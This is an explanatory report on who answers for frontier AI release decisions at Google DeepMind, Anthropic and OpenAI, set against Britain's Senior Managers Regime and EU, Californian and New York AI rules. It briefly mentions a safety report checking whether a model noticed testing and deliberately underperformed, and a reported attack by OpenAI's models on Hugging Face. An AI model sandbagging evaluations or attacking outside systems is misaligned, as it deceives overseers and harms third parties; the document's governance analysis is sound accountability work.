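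A critique on the blog thezvi called it disappointing that the testing institutions were not named, since known testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts. The one exception is Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a controlled trial of whether AI models helped novices with practical laboratory work. The trial included an earlier Gemini model, and Google DeepMind considered the preliminary results. Secrecy about the testers and the councils prevents outsiders from asking either group whether Google described its view accurately.

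### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the handover, Google announced its most powerful model and withheld it from the public. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Google limited initial access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers. Google also gave the US government early access, which the company described as voluntary.

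The experts got access through the Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world. As the headline suggests, the defenders could use the model without its usual guardrails. Google therefore had to decide at least who could be trusted with the less restricted model and when everyone else could have a guarded one.

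The restriction lasted only 13 days. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that on 1 October the general launch still had no date, although Google planned to start with paying developers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's second post on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

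Those 13 days are evidence that Google could still hold back a model after the changes. It had already missed three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro and seems to have gone straight to Gemini 4, since the *Model cards* page lists no card for 3.5 Pro. Google therefore had strong commercial reasons to put its new flagship on sale immediately. The restriction would be hard to explain if the new leadership cared only about speed.

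The restricted release is much weaker evidence about the review bodies. Kavukcuoglu wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", which gives a reason for the restriction but doesn't identify who chose it. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, attributes the decision only to Google. The RSC might have insisted on the restriction against the developers' wishes, Launch Review might have approved the developers' own phased plan, or Kavukcuoglu could have decided alone. Only the first would be strong evidence of an independent check.

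Under version 3.1 of the framework, the governance function could have accepted the remaining risk for vetted defenders but not yet for the public, or given the defenders early access as trusted testers. Either way, that function, whichever body it is, would have made the decision. But Google can also restrict a model for reasons unrelated to the framework.

Politics may have been one reason for the gradual launch. Ginzburg (2026), in *Google unveils a new AI model, but is in no hurry to release it to the public*, noted that the announcement came two days after President Trump gathered leaders of the AI industry to sign a joint safety agreement. An unrestricted launch that week would have looked bad. Google may also have been waiting for the government, which had early access, to report problems. A gradual launch is also useful when a company is short of computing power, though there is no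 direct evidence that Google was.

Knowing what happened during the 13 days would help to separate these explanations. Reviewers might have been waiting for safeguards to pass a test, or defenders might have been fixing the vulnerabilities that Argon had found. If Google had set both dates in advance, the restriction was part of a launch plan. The restriction could still have been a sensible precaution, but it would not show that a committee had stopped anything.

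More people put their names to statements about Argon's safety than to the explanations in April 2025. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's approach on the day of the general release. Dragan had also signed announcements of the framework, so there is some continuity in who explains safety to the public. Before signing for Argon, Kavukcuoglu had signed the announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro and co-signed the one for Gemini 3. A reporter would know whom to ask about Argon, but signing a post is different from having a duty to answer for the decision.

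### Before and after August 2026

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 18 November 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Open to the public | 18 November 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Date on model card | 18 November 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Severe-risk report | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| Framework version | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Misuse risks assessed | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation |
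| Other risks assessed | AI research, with misalignment as an exploratory area | Loss of control, including AI research and alignment |
| Outside testing | Mostly unnamed groups, using a similar earlier version | Separate sections for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation |
| Google's words on the release | "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment" | "requires a phased approach" |

Google kept its basic routine of assessing the same three kinds of misuse, using outside testers for them, and dating the model card to the day of public release. The 13 days of restricted use came before the date on Argon's card, which raises the same question as 2.5 Pro did about what counts as a release. But giving early access to a vetted group of defenders is much less worrying than a public preview.

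Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also more detailed, at least on some subjects. Its CBRN section takes up about 12 pages, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It includes a check on whether the model noticed that it was being tested and deliberately did badly, which could make every other result too reassuring. Other sections cover how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and how Google monitors accounts after launch. This added detail would be surprising if the testers had lost most of their access by October, though longer reports are not always better.

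The report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. This suggests that Argon had not reached the CCL for acceleration, which requires AI progress to speed up substantially from its historical rate. The finding depends on knowing how Google's own researchers use the model, so it could become less reliable if testers lost contact with developers.

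Some of the differences come from the new version of the framework. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts six changes in version 3.1, including the new Tracked Capability Levels and the merging of misalignment with AI research. Gemini 3 Pro was tested for stealth and situational awareness, but version 3.0 had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk in those tests. Version 3.1 made the same subject a tracked level. GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the level's definition "notably vague", so whoever judged Argon had a formal threshold to apply but still had a lot of discretion.

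The law also changed in January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model they release. Google had published Gemini 3 Pro's documents promptly without that law, which suggests it might have done the same for Argon. But the timing of Argon's report can't show that the committees kept up a good habit, because by then a late report could have been illegal.

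The biggest difference between the two releases is the models themselves. Google designed Argon partly for cyber defence and worried that hackers would misuse it, while Gemini 3 Pro had failed all 13 of the newer cyber challenges. The same reviewers applying the same rules might have released Gemini 3 Pro immediately and restricted Argon. With only one release before August and one after, nobody can separate the effect of new leaders from that of a more dangerous model.

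Argon is not a clean test of the new arrangement either. Google DeepMind tests models throughout development, so some of the work on Argon probably took place before Hassabis stepped back, and more of it before the responsibility team's planned move in early September. A model that Google starts developing in 2027 would be a better test.

The smaller Flash models offer a closer comparison, because version 3.1 and SB 53 applied to all of them. The *Model cards* page dates the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash to May 2026, 3.6 Flash to July, 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September. For the whole Gemini family, it lists eight cards dated in the three months from 5 August and four in the three months before. The later count may be inflated because the page shows only the date of each card's latest update, but Google did not stop publishing cards.

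Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, dated eight days after the handover, reports that the company had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". It refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable use, so the documentation at least continued. But staff must have done most of that work under the old leadership, and a minor update to a small model is a weak test of a review committee. Flash models are also probably the least likely to reach a CCL, so their releases can't show whether anyone would have refused one.

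## Named safety officers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose role in decisions about severe risks is set out in writing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had a head of preparedness, who led its work on catastrophic risks, and a committee that recommends safeguards. Both arrangements should make it easier to find out who is responsible for a release than it is at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's has helped somewhat, and OpenAI's much less.

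### What Anthropic's officer does

Anthropic's safety officer post comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic promised in the policy's first version, in September 2023, to appoint an officer. The post still exists three years later.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the officer is "responsible for the implementation of this policy". That includes approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the policy, and making sure the safety work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of violations and decides what the policy means when it is unclear.

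The officer and the chief executive make the biggest decisions together. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its models and argues that the benefits justify them. Internal specialists write a draft and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough and about any resulting plans to develop or release models. They send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

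The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Google DeepMind's reviewers can use much the same argument, but the Frontier Safety Framework does not require them to take it to anyone more senior. Anthropic's extra check seems sensible, since a company in a close race could use this argument to defend almost any release.

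The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the officer a veto, but an officer who works for the chief executive may be reluctant to use it. It also leaves out who appoints the officer and how quickly Anthropic must fill a vacancy.

Anthropic's officer is subject to more checks than any known reviewer at Google DeepMind. Staff can report a suspected violation to someone other than the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, they must be able to take it to a board member. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. About once a year, an outside organisation examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

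### The handover from McCandlish to Kaplan

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (15 October 2024), Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as the new Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, who had held the post for about a year. There was no visible gap between them, and McCandlish stayed at the company, where Kaplan could easily ask him about past decisions. Anthropic also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy.

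Outsiders therefore learned who was leaving the post, who was taking over and what McCandlish would do next, though not why Anthropic made the change. They learned less about the RSC in 2026, when one of its co-chairs changed jobs and Google did not say whether she was keeping her seat.

It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the change of officer affected the review itself, because Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of the policy on the same day. The new version lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left out some standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It argued that the short interval had led to rushed testing. This is plausible, but the company also gave itself more time after missing a deadline.

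They could at least see both changes. Removing the officer would also be hard to hide, because the board must approve any policy revision after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text with a record of what changed. That record has included unflattering changes, such as the July 2026 note that the unredacted Risk Reports would no longer go to all staff with regular clearance.

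Version 3.4 doesn't name the safety officer or require Anthropic to announce a new one, so a reader can't tell from it whether Kaplan still has the job.

McCandlish and Kaplan are both co-founders, which could make the officer more powerful but less independent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned public share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The trust will separately elect a majority of the directors. A co-founder can probably say no to the chief executive more easily than a hired compliance manager can. But a co-founder has spent years building the company with that chief executive, and may find it harder to conclude that its best new product is too dangerous to sell.

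### OpenAI's committee and its head of preparedness

OpenAI splits the work among more people. Its Safety Advisory Group is a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group oversees the company's rules on severe risks and recommends safeguards. Company leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

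OpenAI's head of preparedness has an operational job. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for someone to lead the "technical strategy and execution" of the framework. The head could therefore shape the evidence behind a decision, but the framework gave the decision to company leadership. Anthropic's officer has a much stronger formal position.

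OpenAI has also changed its head of preparedness often. The first, Aleksander Madry, moved to a job on AI reasoning, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* reports. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. Outsiders learned of this from his LinkedIn page. A spokesperson then told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, that OpenAI had recently put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", whose chair was Sandhini Agarwal.

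The next head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026, so the post had no publicly known holder for about ten months. Someone may have been doing the job without the title, but OpenAI was still looking for a permanent head in late December.

The committee and the framework both remained in place during those months, which is decent evidence that a committee can keep working while a named post is empty. It is weaker evidence that the testing stayed as good. OpenAI advertised for someone to lead the technical work, so it probably thought the committee needed that person.

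### The reorganisation of summer 2026

Scandinaro held the post only briefly. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of the month. The company called the change "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

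OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. Its spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". Both accounts have senior staff handling the risks by subject, so they differ less than they seem to. After about five months as head, Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

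OpenAI did not name the executive in charge of this work until 18 August, more than five weeks after the news of Heidecke's departure, and then only in response to a report it disputed. It is still unclear whether Jain is the new vice president or works for that person, and whether anyone now has the title of head of preparedness.

OpenAI continued some form of review. In early August it slowed the release of its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold. Holding back a product it wanted to sell is better evidence of continuity than keeping a committee's name. But The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not identified who made the decision. Outsiders also didn't know who decided to restrict Google's Gemini 4 Argon, even though Google had never had a head of preparedness.

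Splitting the team may have improved some of the work by putting specialists closer to the engineers, the kind of access that Google's responsibility staff feared losing. But each specialist sees only one kind of risk, and someone has to notice when a model is slightly below the threshold in several areas.

The board's committee has been easier for outsiders to follow. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Outsiders therefore know who at least one member of the committee is and what he thinks of the risk, which they don't know about anyone on Launch Review at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's committee is an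 example of how a company can make its reviewers visible without relying on a single safety officer.

### People outside the formal posts

OpenAI also depends on people who are neither officers nor committee members. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

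The person who leads the writing of a safety report has considerable influence over what outsiders learn. They may decide whether a worrying result goes in the summary or deep in the report, and may know which teams tend to send in results late or incomplete. A successor would need time to learn this. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's reports came out later or became less detailed after Robinson left, but two months is too short to judge. Having a head of preparedness or an advisory group would not remove the risk that reports get worse when their lead writer leaves.

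Three other departures had a similar effect. Safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in protest after OpenAI fired them. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had co-led the programme on safety cases. An outside investigator who had been dealing with Korbak would have had to start again with someone else.

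The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because these groups "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They didn't include the head of safety or the head of preparedness. As recent insiders, they presumably knew who had authority, so their choice suggests that the committees mattered more than the named posts.

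Google DeepMind probably depends in the same way on the staff who prepare the RSC's assessments, and the Frontier Safety Framework does not require the company to announce their departures.

### Whether an officer has had to answer for a decision

The best example of an officer explaining a contested decision is Kaplan's defense of Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, which dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. He argued in an interview with TIME magazine that stopping would not help while Anthropic's competitors carried on. Kaplan was a suitable person to ask because, under the current policy, the officer and the chief executive propose such changes.

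By the autumn, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was giving the most prominent explanations. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money but made AI safer. One was to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June while it improved safeguards against cyber attacks. The headline of Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei, who also conceded that the company could have handled some of the criticism better. On 30 November he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

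Amodei gave these explanations as one of the two people who must approve a Risk Report, but a chief executive would probably have defended the company in public anyway. Pichai or Kavukcuoglu could do the same for Google without any change to its framework. The officer's separate view would be more informative, especially if the officer had wanted a longer delay, but Anthropic does not have to publish it.

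Anthropic can be as impersonal as Google about individual models. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote of "our determination" and acknowledged that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. Google DeepMind's "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable" is no vaguer. But Anthropic's policy gives an officer a duty to approve such decisions, so its readers know whom to ask about them.

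The written reports may do more for accountability than the safety officer's title. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on models acting against their developers' intentions, organized as a series of claims. Outside experts can therefore challenge specific claims, and METR did question the methodology, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

There is no public sign that a safety officer at either company has faced consequences for a bad decision. McCandlish returned to being full-time chief technology officer after a year in which Anthropic admitted some minor lapses, but the company did not connect the two. Scandinaro changed jobs within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI called the changes streamlining and did not blame him. Either company may have reprimanded someone privately, and perhaps neither officer has yet made a mistake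 serious enough to test the arrangement.

Naming a safety officer creates only partial accountability. It gives outsiders someone to question, and Anthropic's officer also has written authority to approve or refuse. But a chief executive or board would have to be willing to impose consequences, and no officer's case has yet shown that they would. OpenAI's head of preparedness also did not have the final decision, so it would have been unfair to blame that person for a release that the leadership had approved.

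### How the three companies compare

Anthropic's policy names an office rather than a person, so its wording stayed accurate when Kaplan replaced McCandlish. Google could name a committee in the same way, for example by stating that the RSC must accept the remaining risk before Launch Review considers a release.

The comparison suggests that Google would gain little continuity by replacing its councils with one officer. OpenAI's committee carried on while its named post was empty, and Anthropic's smooth handover depended on another senior co-founder being ready to take over. Google would gain more from copying Anthropic's rules on who must approve a decision and how to record policy changes.

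| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The RSC and the AGI Safety Council, according to Google's descriptions of them | Internal specialists, who draft the Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The "appropriate governance function" accepts the risk, and Launch Review approves the release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Company leadership, overseen by a committee of the board |
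| Is the decision-maker named? | Launch Review is named but its members are not, and the governance function is not identified | Both offices are in the policy, and Anthropic announced the officer's name in 2024 | Only as "leadership", with no individual identified for the August 2026 slowdown |
| Does a change become public? | Not reliably, since Google has no public rule on succession and removed the councils' names without explanation | Changes to the post must appear in the policy, but a new officer's name need not | Often through the press or the person leaving, sometimes weeks later |

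## Laws that fix responsibility on a person or a body

Anthropic could abolish its safety officer post by revising its own policy, and OpenAI has rearranged its safety posts several times. British banks have less freedom, because since 2016 they have had to assign their main responsibilities to named senior managers, whom regulators can fine or ban. The AI laws that apply to Google are much less strict. They mostly require a developer to describe how it governs risk, and a committee can do most of the governing.

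### How senior bankers avoided blame

After the 2008 financial crisis, British taxpayers had to rescue several banks, at a cost that peaked at £133 billion, but few senior bankers were penalised. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards investigated why. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that top bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Regulators faced Thompson's problem of many hands and could rarely get through what the report called an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility".

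Britain already had a system for approving individual bankers, but the commission thought it gave a "largely illusory" impression of control. Regulators had judged whether a person was fit to help run a bank without establishing what that person would be responsible for.

The commission proposed assigning every key responsibility to one senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or leaving the decision to a committee. Banks could still make decisions collectively, as long as one person was accountable for each area.

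Lawyers objected to this. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) argued that the old system had worked reasonably well and that it was unfair to make individuals criminally liable for decisions that boards usually take together. It also criticised a proposal to make managers prove they had acted reasonably. Parliament passed a version of that proposal but dropped it before it took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that a manager did not act reasonably.

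### What the Senior Managers Regime requires

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016 for banks and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. Senior managers include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of the board and of its audit, risk and pay committees. Each needs approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, or both.

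Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document listing what that person answers for. The firm also draws up a map of how the jobs fit together. Some responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, are on a fixed list, and the firm must assign each of them to someone.

The law also imposes a "duty of responsibility". If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager in charge of that area, but only if the manager failed to take the steps a person in the post could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who asked the right questions, challenged weak answers and kept a record should be safe even if something goes wrong.

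Handover rules deal more directly with continuity. A firm must take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information needed for the job, including any unresolved problems, and the previous manager often writes a handover note. If such a rule covered the RSC, a departing co-chair might have to tell the successor that the council had accepted a safety case only because a further test was coming.

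Until 2026, if a senior manager left unexpectedly, a firm could use an unapproved stand-in for up to 12 weeks and had to get a permanent replacement approved in that time. According to HFW, firms now have 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the candidate can do the job until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers also apply to the stand-in.

### Whether the regime has worked

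The most detailed evidence comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and sent a questionnaire to 140 banks and insurers, 120 of which replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the teams that administered it. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

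These results are probably too flattering. A bank has reason to be polite when its regulator asks about the regulator's own rules, and the PRA acknowledged this problem. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions. The small sample matters less, since 120 replies can be enough if they are honest and the firms are typical. The FCA's earlier *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* relied on interviews with 45 people and did not check their answers against documents.

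A separate survey of bank employees is more convincing because employees had less reason to please the PRA. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The improvement is modest, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. It also covered more staff over time, so some of the change may be due to differences in who answered.

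In the PRA's survey, 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers, the result most relevant to continuity and the highest figure for any of the 11 areas in the question. Naming an individual seems to have made banks less dependent on that individual in at least one way, although people often assume it does the opposite. The person taking over a named responsibility wants to know exactly what they are inheriting, and has more reason to insist on finding out than a new member of a committee of 12.

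The regime lets banks keep their committees while making named people responsible. The chair of a bank's risk committee is a senior manager under the regime, and the committee still meets and makes decisions. Most firms in the survey thought individual responsibilities complemented the collective responsibility of the board, though a few reported some tension.

Half of those surveyed also said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some blamed uncertainty about what they needed to document. Caution may be more welcome in AI safety, where delaying a dangerous model by three weeks to finish a test could be well worth the lost revenue. But a nervous manager might spend those three weeks collecting signatures, which would protect the manager without making the model safer.

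### How often managers face consequences

Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts. That is about one report a year for every 2,200 posts. Firms also reported nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut a responsible person's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that the regime had increased these cuts.

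Penalties from regulators are rare as well. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in reply to a freedom of information request that, of the investigations into senior managers it had closed since the start of 2022, two had ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* estimates that about 0.02% of senior-manager posts are under FCA investigation at any time.

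Few penalties could mean that managers now behave well, or that regulators still struggle to prove individual fault. The PRA says it uses the regime mainly in ordinary supervision, by asking a bank which manager will fix a problem and what will happen if that person doesn't. If this works, which is plausible, most of the benefit never appears in enforcement statistics, so the regime's success is hard to check from outside.

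One case closely resembles the release of an AI model. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' data to a new computer platform. The platform immediately had serious technical failures, which affected every branch and a large share of the bank's 5.2 million customers. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had assured the board that the main supplier was ready without making sure that TSB had enough evidence for this. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. TSB had already received fines of £48.65 million.

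A Gemini safety case gives senior people a similar assurance that a system is ready. TSB's board relied on Abarca's word, and the PRA could trace the failure to him because he was responsible for the bank's compliance with the outsourcing rules. If a Gemini model caused serious harm, a regulator might first have to work out who had assured whom. Still, Abarca's fine came about five years after the failure and was much smaller than the bank's, so the case is better evidence that the regime can identify a responsible person than that it deters people.

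The case of Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, is more famous but less informative about shared decisions, because it was about one man's honesty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned him from senior posts because he had approved a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025, as the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) reports. The tribunal cut his £1.8 million fine by 40% because Barclays had withheld shares he was due, according to The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025). The case shows that the regime can reach the top of a large bank.

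### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government still supports individual accountability but thinks the regime creates too much paperwork. It consulted on changes in July 2025 and published its decisions on 22 April 2026. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the government's and regulators' shared aim of halving the burden on firms. The government plans to remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from statute and let the regulators write their own. Firms could also fill some senior posts by notifying a regulator instead of waiting for approval.

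These changes need an Act of Parliament. The regulators made smaller changes themselves, and most of those took effect on 24 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026).

Firms particularly disliked updating the statements for temporary delegation, interim cover and new reporting lines, understandably, since many of these changes are trivial. But information about such changes is what outsiders most lack about Google DeepMind in 2026, when a co-chair changed jobs and a testing team moved to a new division. Some respondents to the consultation thought the statutory rules helped stop firms from diluting responsibilities. Others warned that with fewer approvals, regulators would learn less about turnover among senior managers.

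### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and the European Commission (2025) says companies can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with these duties. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the code.

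The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers were therefore due to begin on 2 August 2026, three days before Google announced that Hassabis was stepping back.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company to have a safety framework that describes how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The code's eighth commitment separates four jobs: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the work is effective.

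Under the code, a committee of the board or another suitable independent body, such as a council, can do the first job. The second should go to executives who run activities such as research or product development, and the third to at least one executive who does not run such activities, such as a chief risk officer. A company can assign the jobs differently if it meets the commitment in another way, but following this pattern is the safest course.

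Kavukcuoglu would be an obvious choice to manage the risks at Google because he runs both the research and Gemini, but those same roles would rule him out as the person who monitors that work. The RSC might qualify as an overseer, though its independence would be questionable if many of its members also release products. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) warned that the code's guidelines might conflict with companies' existing "responsibility concepts", and Google's overlapping councils are a good example of what would need to be resolved.

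The code focuses on posts and bodies, so a company can describe its arrangements without naming anyone. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. A log must explain how and why the text changed. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to manage the risks. Officials at the AI Office may therefore know which body the "appropriate governance function" is, even though readers of Google's website do not.

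### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Google's revenue is far above that threshold, and its largest Gemini models almost certainly exceed the computing threshold.

According to Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must publish a framework covering, among other things, their "internal governance practices" for putting their safety processes into effect. The law lets each company choose its practices, so it could use either a council or a single officer. Developers must update their frameworks at least once a year or when they make a "material modification", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must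 publish a materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the three councils from its framework without saying why. If it had done so a few months later, that last duty would have required it to publish a reason, assuming the change counted as material.

But SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write less in their frameworks, because a developer can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own framework or for making a materially false statement about following it. This adds to the legal advantage of loose wording such as "appropriate governance function". Requiring a minimum list of details, like the fixed list in British banking, would remove much of that advantage.

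New York's legislature initially went further in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill required large developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", the National Law Review reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

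The amendments to the RAISE Act probably removed the duty to designate senior personnel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they aligned the Act with SB 53, which has no such duty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* leaves some doubt, because it describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". Even the original wording would have let Google designate several people, such as both co-chairs of the RSC.

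New York could still decide later to require AI companies to name a responsible person. The amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, and the department already requires many banks and insurers to have a chief information security officer. Officials used to that requirement might well want an equivalent at an AI company, though this is speculation.

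| Rule | Would a committee satisfy it? | Must the responsible person or body be named? | Must a change be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Senior Managers Regime | No. A committee can decide, but an individual must answer for each area | Yes, to the regulator, and senior managers also appear on a public register | Yes, new managers and changes to their responsibilities |
| EU code of practice | For oversight, yes. It expects executives to manage and monitor the risks | The allocation must be described to the AI Office, but personal names are not required | Yes, if the framework changes |
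| California's SB 53 | Yes | No. The public framework must describe governance practices | Only if it materially modifies the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably | Probably not, unless the department adds a rule | Probably as in California |

All three AI laws penalize the company for poor governance. None of them lets a regulator ban an executive from the industry, as British regulators can do to a banker who fails to meet the duties in their statement of responsibilities.

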